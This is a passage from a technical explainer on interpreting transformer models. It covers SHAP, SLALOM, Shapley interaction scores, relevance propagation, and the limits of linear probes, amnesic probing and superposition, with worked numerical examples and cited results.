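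BERT classifies a text at its start token. Leemann and colleagues treat this token like any other in their proof, but a text that begins with it doesn't consist of identical tokens, so the proof doesn't strictly cover BERT as people use it. The model must still recover $k$ from a weight proportional to $1/k$. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves that an MLP needs a width proportional to the length of the text to do this accurately. Long texts therefore need a wide MLP, but the growth is far from exponential. BERT has 3,072 neurons per layer and the artificial reviews had at most 30 words, so it probably could have represented the additive rule but failed to learn it. Yehudai and colleagues also found that Gemini and Gemma models count worse as the number of different tokens grows. They attribute this to crowded embeddings, which is a different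 problem from the softmax.

The proof compares texts of different lengths, which SHAP produces when it deletes tokens. If SHAP instead replaces each removed token with a mask token, the length stays at $n$. If the mask has a value of zero and the same attention score as the words, each remaining word adds $1/n$ of its value to the head's output regardless of the others, so the head is exactly additive. The head stops being additive when the mask's score differs from the words' scores, because the softmax then shifts weight between them. Later parts of the model can also add interactions.

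The theorem rules out an exact match between a transformer and an additive model over texts of all lengths. It doesn't show how large the mismatch is for the particular text being explained. Shapley values exist and satisfy completeness whether or not the model is additive.

Leemann and colleagues' own results show that SHAP can remain useful. In a deletion test, they removed the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, with a larger fall counting as better. Averaged over three transformers, SHAP scored 0.868 on film reviews and 0.854 on restaurant reviews, the highest averages in the comparison, though its lead on film reviews was well within the margin of error. This test uses only the ranking of the tokens, not the size of their scores.

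### SLALOM: two scores per token

To get better predictions, Leemann and colleagues replaced the additive model with one that contains a softmax. They call it SLALOM, for "softmax-linked additive log odds model". It gives each token a value $v$, which is the output when the text contains only that token, and an importance $s$, which determines how much that value weighs against the others. For a text $t$, the predicted log odds are

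$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The four-layer BERT mentioned above gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", -2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". To match the first two scores, an additive model has to give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position, so it predicts -2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM with equal importances predicts $0.5\times2.5+0.5\times(-2.6)=-0.05$, almost exactly BERT's score.

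When two tokens differ in importance, we can calculate the difference from their scores alone and together. Suppose "good" alone scores 2, "the" alone scores 0.4, and the two together score 1.84. The weight of "good" is then $(1.84-0.4)/(2-0.4)=0.9$, and its importance exceeds that of "the" by $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. The model can then predict the scores of other texts. Adding a second "the" should lower the score slightly, to 1.71, because it takes some weight away from "good".

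If a transformer follows SLALOM exactly, $2m-1$ runs are enough to find the scores of $m$ different tokens. Using so few is numerically unstable in practice, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to many more runs. The faster version of their method uses random two-token texts. The other version, meant for fidelity, uses copies of the original text with up to five tokens deleted. In tests of how well each method predicted the change in output after deleting up to ten random tokens, this second version had up to 70 percent less squared error than the next best method. With 5,000 samples, it took about 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 12 for SHAP.

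Better predictions did not always bring better rankings. In the deletion test on restaurant reviews, the high-fidelity version averaged 0.687, well below SHAP and also below the fast version's 0.801. Part of the reason may be how Leemann and colleagues combine each token's two scores into one for ranking. Under SLALOM, giving token $i$ slightly more weight changes the output in proportion to $\alpha_i(v_i-F)$, so a mildly positive word lowers the score of a very positive text. Their ranking score, $v_ie^{s_i}$, leaves out the comparison with $F$.

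SLALOM is also limited by its formula, a weighted average, which always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. No choice of importances can therefore reproduce the earlier "not good" example, in which the pair scored lower than either word alone. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

The paper recommends SLALOM only for models with attention-like behaviour. It tested how well SLALOM's scores picked out the words that human readers had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Importance scores reached 0.81 for BERT and 0.71 for BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, but only 0.44 for Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Mamba's value scores did better, at 0.62. Agreement with human readers doesn't establish what a model relied on, and a single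 non-transformer model isn't much evidence. On a small feed-forward network without attention, SLALOM beat SHAP in the deletion test by 0.96 to 0.80.

### Shapley interaction scores

Another response to non-additivity is to keep the Shapley approach and also score groups of tokens. For a pair $i,j$ and a set $T$ of other tokens, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

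where $v$ is again the value function. For "not good" this gives $-1.5+0.5-2+0=-3$, the amount that ordinary SHAP had to split between the two words. In longer texts, the Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ over all sets $T$, with weight $1/\big((n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}\big)$ for each. Similar formulas exist for larger groups.

With two copies of "perfect" and a constant output of 1.5, the pair's interaction is $1.5-1.5-1.5+0=-1.5$. A reader who sees this next to the individual scores of 0.75 can tell that the copies are redundant. With $n$ copies, however, each pair's score shrinks to $-1.5/(n-1)$, and pairs aren't enough for an exact account. If we write the output as a sum of single-token terms plus corrections for pairs, triples and so on, the terms are +1.5 for each token, -1.5 for each pair, +1.5 for each triple, alternating in this way up to the whole text. This is a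 clumsy description of softmax averaging, which SLALOM describes with a single value of 1.5. However, SLALOM is clumsy with negation, which interaction scores handle well.

The number of scores also grows quickly. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and exact calculation still requires all $2^n$ sets of tokens. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), one earlier framework for interaction scores didn't scale past about 20 inputs, while *SPEX* (2025) reached about 1,000. SPEX writes the value function as a sum of Fourier terms. The sign of each term depends on whether an odd or even number of tokens from a particular group are present. SPEX searches for the few large terms, then calculates the Shapley values and interaction scores from them with simple formulas.

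*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy among earlier methods. SHAP-IQ is fast but its estimates vary a lot. KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, is accurate but needs an impractical number of model runs. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts Fourier terms from the trees, but the extraction time grows exponentially with tree depth.

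Thies and colleagues' own method, ProxySHAP, also starts with decision trees. It runs the model on a sample of token sets, trains the trees to predict the outputs, and then calculates the trees' interaction scores exactly, in time proportional to the size of the trees. The trees only approximate the model, so ProxySHAP can use the same sample to estimate the interactions in the remaining error and add them as a correction. This correction is noisy for large groups, because for groups of up to $k$ tokens out of $n$, its variance can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players (here, tokens), or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For triples in a 100-token text, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 runs.

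Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. These errors measure the distance from the exact interaction scores, not whether the exact scores would help anyone understand the model.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the many model runs by passing the answer's logit backward through the layers, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it. In a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. Apart from what the model's built-in constants absorb, the total stays the same in every layer, so the token scores add up to the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues,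 2025) compares several versions of LRP.

Attention is not linear, so LRP needs a special rule for it. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants. With fixed weights, the head's output is a sum of weighted values, and additive scores fit it exactly. The scores measure what each value contributed given the weights, but not how the tokens determined those weights. In the example of repeated copies of "perfect", each copy has a weight of $1/n$ and gets a score of $1.5/n$, the same as from SHAP. This score doesn't account for the increase in the other copies' weights if one were deleted.

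AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't hold the weights constant. It divides the relevance of each product of weight and value equally between the two, then passes the weight's half on to the attention scores. Let $x_i$ be an attention score, $\alpha_i$ the corresponding weight, and $R_{\alpha_i}$ the relevance that the weight received. The score then gets

$$R_{x_i}=x_i\Big(R_{\alpha_i}-\alpha_i\sum_j R_{\alpha_j}\Big)$$

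This rule takes into account that raising one weight lowers the others, but it doesn't keep the total constant. If a single head produces the 1.5 for our $n$ copies, their weights together receive 0.75. The bracket is then $0.75/n-(1/n)\times0.75=0$, so the attention scores get nothing and the copies share only the 0.75 that went to their values. Zero makes sense here because with identical values it doesn't matter where the attention goes. Arras and colleagues justify the change in the total by noting that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input, like the constant term in a linear layer.

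*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position, because they ignore positional embeddings. Its version treats each input as a token-position pair and uses separate propagation rules for the common types of positional encoding.

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They used each method to explain the logit difference between the two forms and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores. The comparison included ALTI-Logit, which also holds the attention weights constant but doesn't trace contributions back through the MLPs, and the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in each token's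 embedding.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The best method depends on the model. AttnLRP leads clearly on Llama but trails both methods with constant attention weights on GPT-2, and larger versions of the two models show the same pattern. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the two architectures share most of their components. It is therefore unclear in advance which method to trust on a new model. Even AttnLRP on the small Llama model gave the subject only 39 percent of the total positive relevance. The rest may be error, or the model may really have used other words. The test can't distinguish between the two, because it is based on the assumption that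 a model that picks the right verb form used the subject to do so.

That comparison left out SHAP, but Leemann and colleagues included both SHAP and AttnLRP in their deletion test. AttnLRP averaged 0.850 on film reviews and 0.788 on restaurant reviews, somewhat below SHAP's 0.868 and 0.854. AttnLRP took about 0.02 seconds per explanation, while SHAP with 5,000 samples took over 500 times as long. Unlike SHAP, AttnLRP needs access to the model's weights and a separate implementation for each architecture.

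## What a linear probe shows, and what it does not

SHAP and relevance propagation score input tokens, while a linear probe tests whether a property can be read from the model's activations. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property, or even that it organizes its activations around it.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model that reads "The pictures of Martha" keeps track of the subject's grammatical number. The procedure has four steps:

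1. Choose the property (singular or plural), a layer and a token position, such as the residual stream after layer 6 at the last token.
2. Run the model on many labelled prompts, such as "The picture of Martha" and "The letters from Anne", and save the activation at that place each time.
3. Fit a linear map from the activations to the labels, without changing the model's own weights.
4. Test the map on prompts that the fit did not use.

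For a property with several possible labels, the map usually has the form

$$p=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $A$ is a learned matrix with one row per label, $b$ is a learned vector, and $p$ holds a probability for each label. With two labels, only the difference between the two rows matters, so the probe reads the activation along a single direction. For a numerical property, researchers fit a linear regression and report $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

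High accuracy on new prompts supports only the conclusion that a linear readout of this activation predicts the property this well on prompts like those in the training set. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing, because the model might encode it nonlinearly. For example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict from activations whether a language model would answer a question correctly. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one model set to reason at length, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76.

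However, a sufficiently expressive probe can memorize a task regardless of the model it is attached to, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model (Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*).

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorize labels. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

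They used activations from ELMo, a recurrent network that predates BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was 4.5 points, against 26 for the linear probe. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore have come from word identities being easier to read there.

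*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is a lookup table. Such a control can detect whether a probe has memorized words, but not whether it has used other shortcuts.

Researchers can design a control to test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would restore the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes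 in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Random networks and the reverse test

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) bases this argument on a classical result about random features. A wide network with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. If the network is wide enough, that sum can approximate almost any property that varies smoothly with the input.

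Kutluozen and colleagues propose also testing the reverse, by predicting the activations from the properties. If $z$ is the vector of properties and $h$ the activation, they calculate

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-(Wz+\mu)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathbb{E}h\rVert^2}$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the matrix and vector that fit best, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs. The result is the share of the activations' variance that is a linear function of the properties. Suppose an activation has five independent entries with equal variance and the first entry equals the property. A probe then predicts the property perfectly, so the forward $R^2$ is 1, but the property accounts for only a fifth of the variance, and the reverse $R^2$ is 0.2.

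A simulation tested this with two properties, the coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed random layer turned each point into 256 cosine values, which were the input to a two-layer network. With random weights, the forward $R^2$ was already close to 1 at a width of about 100, so ordinary probing couldn't distinguish an untrained network from a trained one. The reverse $R^2$ could, because it levelled off near 0.2 for random networks but was 0.99 at a width of 1,024 for networks trained to output the coordinates with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, trained networks had the same perfect forward $R^2$ but a reverse $R^2$ of only 0.78.

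The real models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested were mainly vision transformers, and none were language models. On drawn scenes, a probe recovered the positions of people and animals from the image model DINOv3 with a forward $R^2$ of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. At this width of 768, training still clearly improved the forward $R^2$, but the proportional difference in reverse $R^2$ was much larger, at 0.18 with trained weights and 0.02 with random ones.

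A low reverse $R^2$ doesn't mean that a property lacks a direction of its own. In the five-entry example the property has its own direction, yet no single property could score above 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide the score by the highest value possible for the given activations. Even then, in a language model that encodes thousands of features, any one of them, such as grammatical number, may account for a tiny share of the variance. Low-variance or overlapping directions also score badly, and superposition can make a linear probe fail on a property that the model represents linearly. A simpler precaution is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and see how much of the accuracy remains.

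### Information the model contains but doesn't use

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate true from false statements using a model's activations. The classifier succeeded in early to middle layers, which shows only that truth is decodable there for these statements. The paper goes further and takes this success to mean that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" in those layers.

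Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a model uses what probes find in it, on a task with a known formula. They trained small GPT-style transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Each prompt gives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, counted from the right starting at zero. The answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

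where the brackets mean rounding down and mod means the remainder after division by $B$. For example, 255 is $15\times16+15$, so in base 16 both its digit 0 and its digit 1 are 15, and its digit 2 is 0. Three separately trained ten-layer models averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data.

The formula suggests a sequence of steps: calculate $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for the result of each step, and the probe results seemed to confirm that the model follows this sequence. At the token for $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, a probe predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 after the first layer. The quotient $N/B^D$ was most decodable after the third layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 both before and after rounding. The probe for the final answer reached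 an $R^2$ of 0.94 after the last layer, at one of the positions where the model produces its output. A linear regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ did much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients.

Probes could also decode the intermediate results substantially from the untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training, which should have raised doubts. For the quotients at the token for $D$, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score.

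Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the token for $D$. Blocking it in all layers reduced accuracy to 32 percent, and blocking it in only the first two reduced accuracy to 73 percent. Blocking it in only the last six left accuracy at 99.75 percent. The model therefore depended mainly on what the output positions read from this token early on. They may still have been reading a quotient, since the quotients were already quite decodable in the early layers.

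Darade and Thorat tested this with a patching experiment. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the token for $D$ with those from a second prompt, and left the rest of the original run unchanged. Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, which is 15, and the second prompt asks for digit 1 of 100, which is 6. If the output positions read the quotient at this token, the patch should change the answer. But the model kept its original answer every time when the second prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When the second prompt differed only in $D$, the model gave that prompt's answer in 99.84 percent of cases. The output positions were therefore reading the digit position from this token, not the quotient.

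Consistent with this, a search for a smaller set of attention connections that could still do the task found that about a fifth of those considered preserved 93 percent accuracy. These connections carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ along mostly separate routes that met only at the output positions.

The probe and intervention results differ because a probe can use any direction in the activation, while the output positions receive only what the key and value matrices pass on. Darade and Thorat also point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Calculations that are useful at the output positions may therefore produce related quantities at other tokens, where nothing uses them. The untrained networks show that the architecture and the structure of the data can also make quantities decodable.

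Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still calculate a quotient there. The study covers only small models trained on a single task, but it clearly shows that a model can contain an accurate intermediate result at a plausible place without passing it on from there.

### Removing the property

Amnesic probing tries to turn a probe into a causal test. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They train a linear probe for the property and delete the direction it uses. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

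$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

They then train another probe on the new activations, delete its direction, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting directions can damage the model whatever those directions encode, so they also run the experiment with the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's final layer. BERT had to predict each word of a text, and in this version of the task it could see the word itself, so its accuracy before any removal was 94 percent. The numbers below are percentages.

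| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
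| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect the start and end of a phrase fairly well, but removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers instead. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal.

The drops for the other properties are harder to interpret. To remove grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional activation, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. For two of them, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. They also tried a method that deletes fewer directions,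 one per label. Each direction is the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. Removing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions and lowered word prediction from 94 to 79 percent, while deleting 41 random directions had almost no effect. BERT seems to rely on something in those directions, but far less than the original drop to 7 percent suggested.

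Even a more precise method may delete directions that also encode other properties. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on a correlated property even when the target property alone would allow perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Using the correlated property can widen that margin.

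They illustrate the problem with gender and profession. Suppose the sign of an activation's first entry encodes gender and the sign of its second encodes profession. Most people in the data have activations (1, 1) or (-1, -1), and a few have (3, -1) or (-3, 1). The first entry alone separates the genders perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two entries also does so, with a margin of about 1.41, so training will favour it. Deleting this probe's direction turns both (1, 1) and (-1, -1) into (0, 0). A classifier that used only the second entry can then no longer predict profession for most people. A researcher who saw its accuracy drop would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender.

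Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on text. Removing the property destroyed more task information as its correlation with the task increased, until the classifier was guessing at random. The one-direction-per-label method is also vulnerable to this problem, because the average activations for two labels also differ in any correlated property.

Elazar and colleagues recognized the risk, so as a further check they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for four of the properties and almost fully for the finer part-of-speech labels, but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had clearly destroyed other information too. The check is not conclusive, because the returned labels can also help BERT compensate for lost correlated information.

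Amnesic probing can also miss a property that matters, so unchanged accuracy does not prove that a model ignores the property. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. By design, the right answer depends on two properties: how the swapped phrases are related ("dog" and "animal", for example) and whether the context reverses the direction of inference, as "not" does. Removing both properties from one RoBERTa model left its accuracy at about 80 percent. Removing the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Rozanova and colleagues think the procedure deleted too few directions from a very large activation to make a difference. It also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear classifier may still have had access to the rest.

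### Probes on new kinds of data

Researchers usually test a probe on examples from the same source as its training data. A probe that has learned a peculiarity of that source will pass such a test and fail elsewhere. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, checked for this using 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections in seven languages. They trained probes to predict the writers' proficiency from the activations of seven embedding models, which are transformers that turn a text into a single vector.

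The probes' predictions were scored with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors count more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, but 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training. Their lead over a simple baseline, which used only the length of essays, sentences and words, shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

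Nearly all the Italian essays are at level A2 or B1, so a probe that recognizes Italian can guess the level without judging the writing. However, the baseline's score also fell by about 0.11, roughly half as much as the probes'. Some of the probes' drop may therefore come from differences between the collections, such as how strictly teachers graded the essays, which would affect even a good measure of proficiency.

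Probes for truth can fail more severely. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they consistently rated false statements as truer than true ones. They may have been detecting whether the statement would be true without the "not". The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers, so one couldn't tell from high accuracy on familiar statements which layer's probe to trust.

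*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that see only the wording of a statement. Probes for Llama-2-13B trained on number comparisons judged Spanish-English translations with 97 percent accuracy, while the wording classifier was at chance. This is good evidence that the probes had learned more than wording. But a probe for the same model trained only on statements that one number is "larger" than another scored 7 percent on statements with "smaller". The corresponding probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55 percent.

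When a probe fails on new data, the model may still encode the information in another direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained to detect correct answers on one dataset had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, yet new probes trained on the second dataset reached 0.99. The two directions were almost at right angles. Training on varied data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred to some kinds of dishonesty but not others, while a single probe trained on all the kinds worked on each of them. Because that probe's training data included every kind it was tested on, the result doesn't show how well it would work on a new one.

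Probes can transfer better when the model changes but the type of input stays the same. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe prompts in four base models and applied them unchanged to two later models derived from each. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the original set of prompts changed by no more than 0.027. The old direction preserves about 82 percent of a difference along the new one even after a 35-degree rotation. On a separate set of prompts not used in training, the change in AUROC ranged from -0.015 to +0.053.

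## How overlapping and curved representations mislead probes

When feature directions overlap, the error in a linear probe's reading depends on which features are active together.

### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three features that share a two-dimensional activation. The features' directions are the unit vectors $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, set 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If the features have the values $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the activation is $h=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$, and reading the first feature by dot product gives

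$$w_1\cdot h=f_1-\tfrac12(f_2+f_3)$$

Suppose each feature is either active, with a value of 1, or inactive, with a value of 0:

| Active features | Reading for feature 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Feature 1 alone | 1 |
| Feature 1 and one other | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 |
| One other | -0.5 |
| Both others | -1 |

A probe with a threshold of 0.25 is right in every row except the one with all three features active. There the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, exactly as when nothing is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. If the features are active independently, this happens on one input in a million when each is active 1 percent of the time, and on one in eight when each is active half the time. Readout from overlapping directions therefore works well when features are sparse.

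Rare combinations of features can still mislead a probe. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July". "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so a model may give them similar directions, which makes "Christmas" easier to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "Christmas" direction has a dot product of 0.5 with "December" and -0.5 with "July". In texts about December, the reading for "Christmas" is 1.5 if the text mentions Christmas and 0.5 if it doesn't, so a probe trained on these texts would put its threshold near 1. The reading for "Christmas in July" is only 0.5, so the probe misses the mention of Christmas.

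### Linear representation and linear access

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. They are linearly accessible if every feature $i$ also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation stays close to $f_i$ on all the inputs in question. That dot product is

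$$b_i\cdot h=f_i\,(b_i\cdot w_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}f_j\,(b_i\cdot w_j)$$

so $b_i\cdot w_i$ must be close to 1, and the interference from the other active features must add up to little.

A probe vector can differ from the direction of the feature it detects. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), the probe vector (1, -0.75) recovers the value of "cat" exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. But it points 37 degrees away from the direction of "cat". Adding this vector to the activation to make the model treat a text as being about cats would also lower the value of "happy" by 0.94.

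The three directions at 120 degrees show how a linear representation can lack linear access. Suppose the features, which can take any value from 0 to 1, have values 0.4, 1 and 0. The three readings are -0.1, 0.8 and -0.7, so the first feature reads below zero, which is what it would read if no feature were active. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers the original values by subtracting the smallest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5. This works whenever at most two features are active, and no linear probe can match it. If the three features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear regression has an $R^2$ of only 2/3 for each, however rarely they are active.

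Suppose an activation represents a larger number of features, $m$, with at most $k$ active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that if a linear readout has to work for every possible combination, the activation's width must grow almost in proportion to $k^2$. In the worst case, all the overlaps push a reading in the same direction, so each overlap must be smaller than the permitted error divided by $k$. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the width, so making them $k$ times smaller requires a width $k^2$ times larger. Nonlinear decoding needs a width of only about $k\log(m/k)$.

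Vompa points out that the worst case is not typical. Overlaps between random directions push both up and down and partly cancel, so a width proportional to $k$ is usually enough for linear readout as well. In the absence of noise, all the readings for a given combination are within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the width $d$ satisfies

$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

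For a million features, an error of up to 0.5 and a 1 percent risk of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions if 100 features are active and 3,100 if 20 are. A typical transformer has 4,096. The formula is conservative, but nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model, so we can't use it to tell whether linear readout is safe. It also assumes that feature directions are random, which they aren't in a trained model.

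### New combinations of familiar features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when familiar features occur in new combinations. In its smallest example, three features share two dimensions, and a probe has to decide whether feature 1 is above 0.5. The training data pairs feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data.

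With the directions at 120 degrees, a probe can classify every training example correctly by using a vector whose dot product is 1 with $w_1$ and 0 with $w_2$. Because the three directions add up to zero, the vector's dot product with $w_3$ must be -1. The probe therefore returns either $f_1$ or $-f_3$ in training, but $f_1-f_3$ in the test. If feature 1 is 0.9 and feature 3 is 0.6, the result is 0.3, and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as below the threshold. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the cases where feature 1 is above the threshold, and its accuracy is 62.5 percent. The nonlinear decoder described above would classify every case correctly.

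The main experiments used between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with ten active in each example. A random matrix compressed the features into fewer dimensions, for example, 100 features into 47 dimensions. In training, feature 1 occurred only with other features from the first half of the list. In the test, it occurred only with features from the second half, all of which had also appeared in training.

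Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover all the features at once. With 10,000 features, the average correlation between its estimates and the true values fell to 0.07 even on familiar combinations of features, so new combinations can't be the cause. Overlap probably contributed, but a shortage of data may have too, since each feature was active in only about five of the 5,000 training examples on average. Yet the probe's estimates for feature 1 had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations. A researcher who tested only that feature would not have noticed that the estimates for most of the others were nearly useless.

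The researchers also gave a nonlinear method the true directions. For each activation, it searches for the feature values $f$ that minimize

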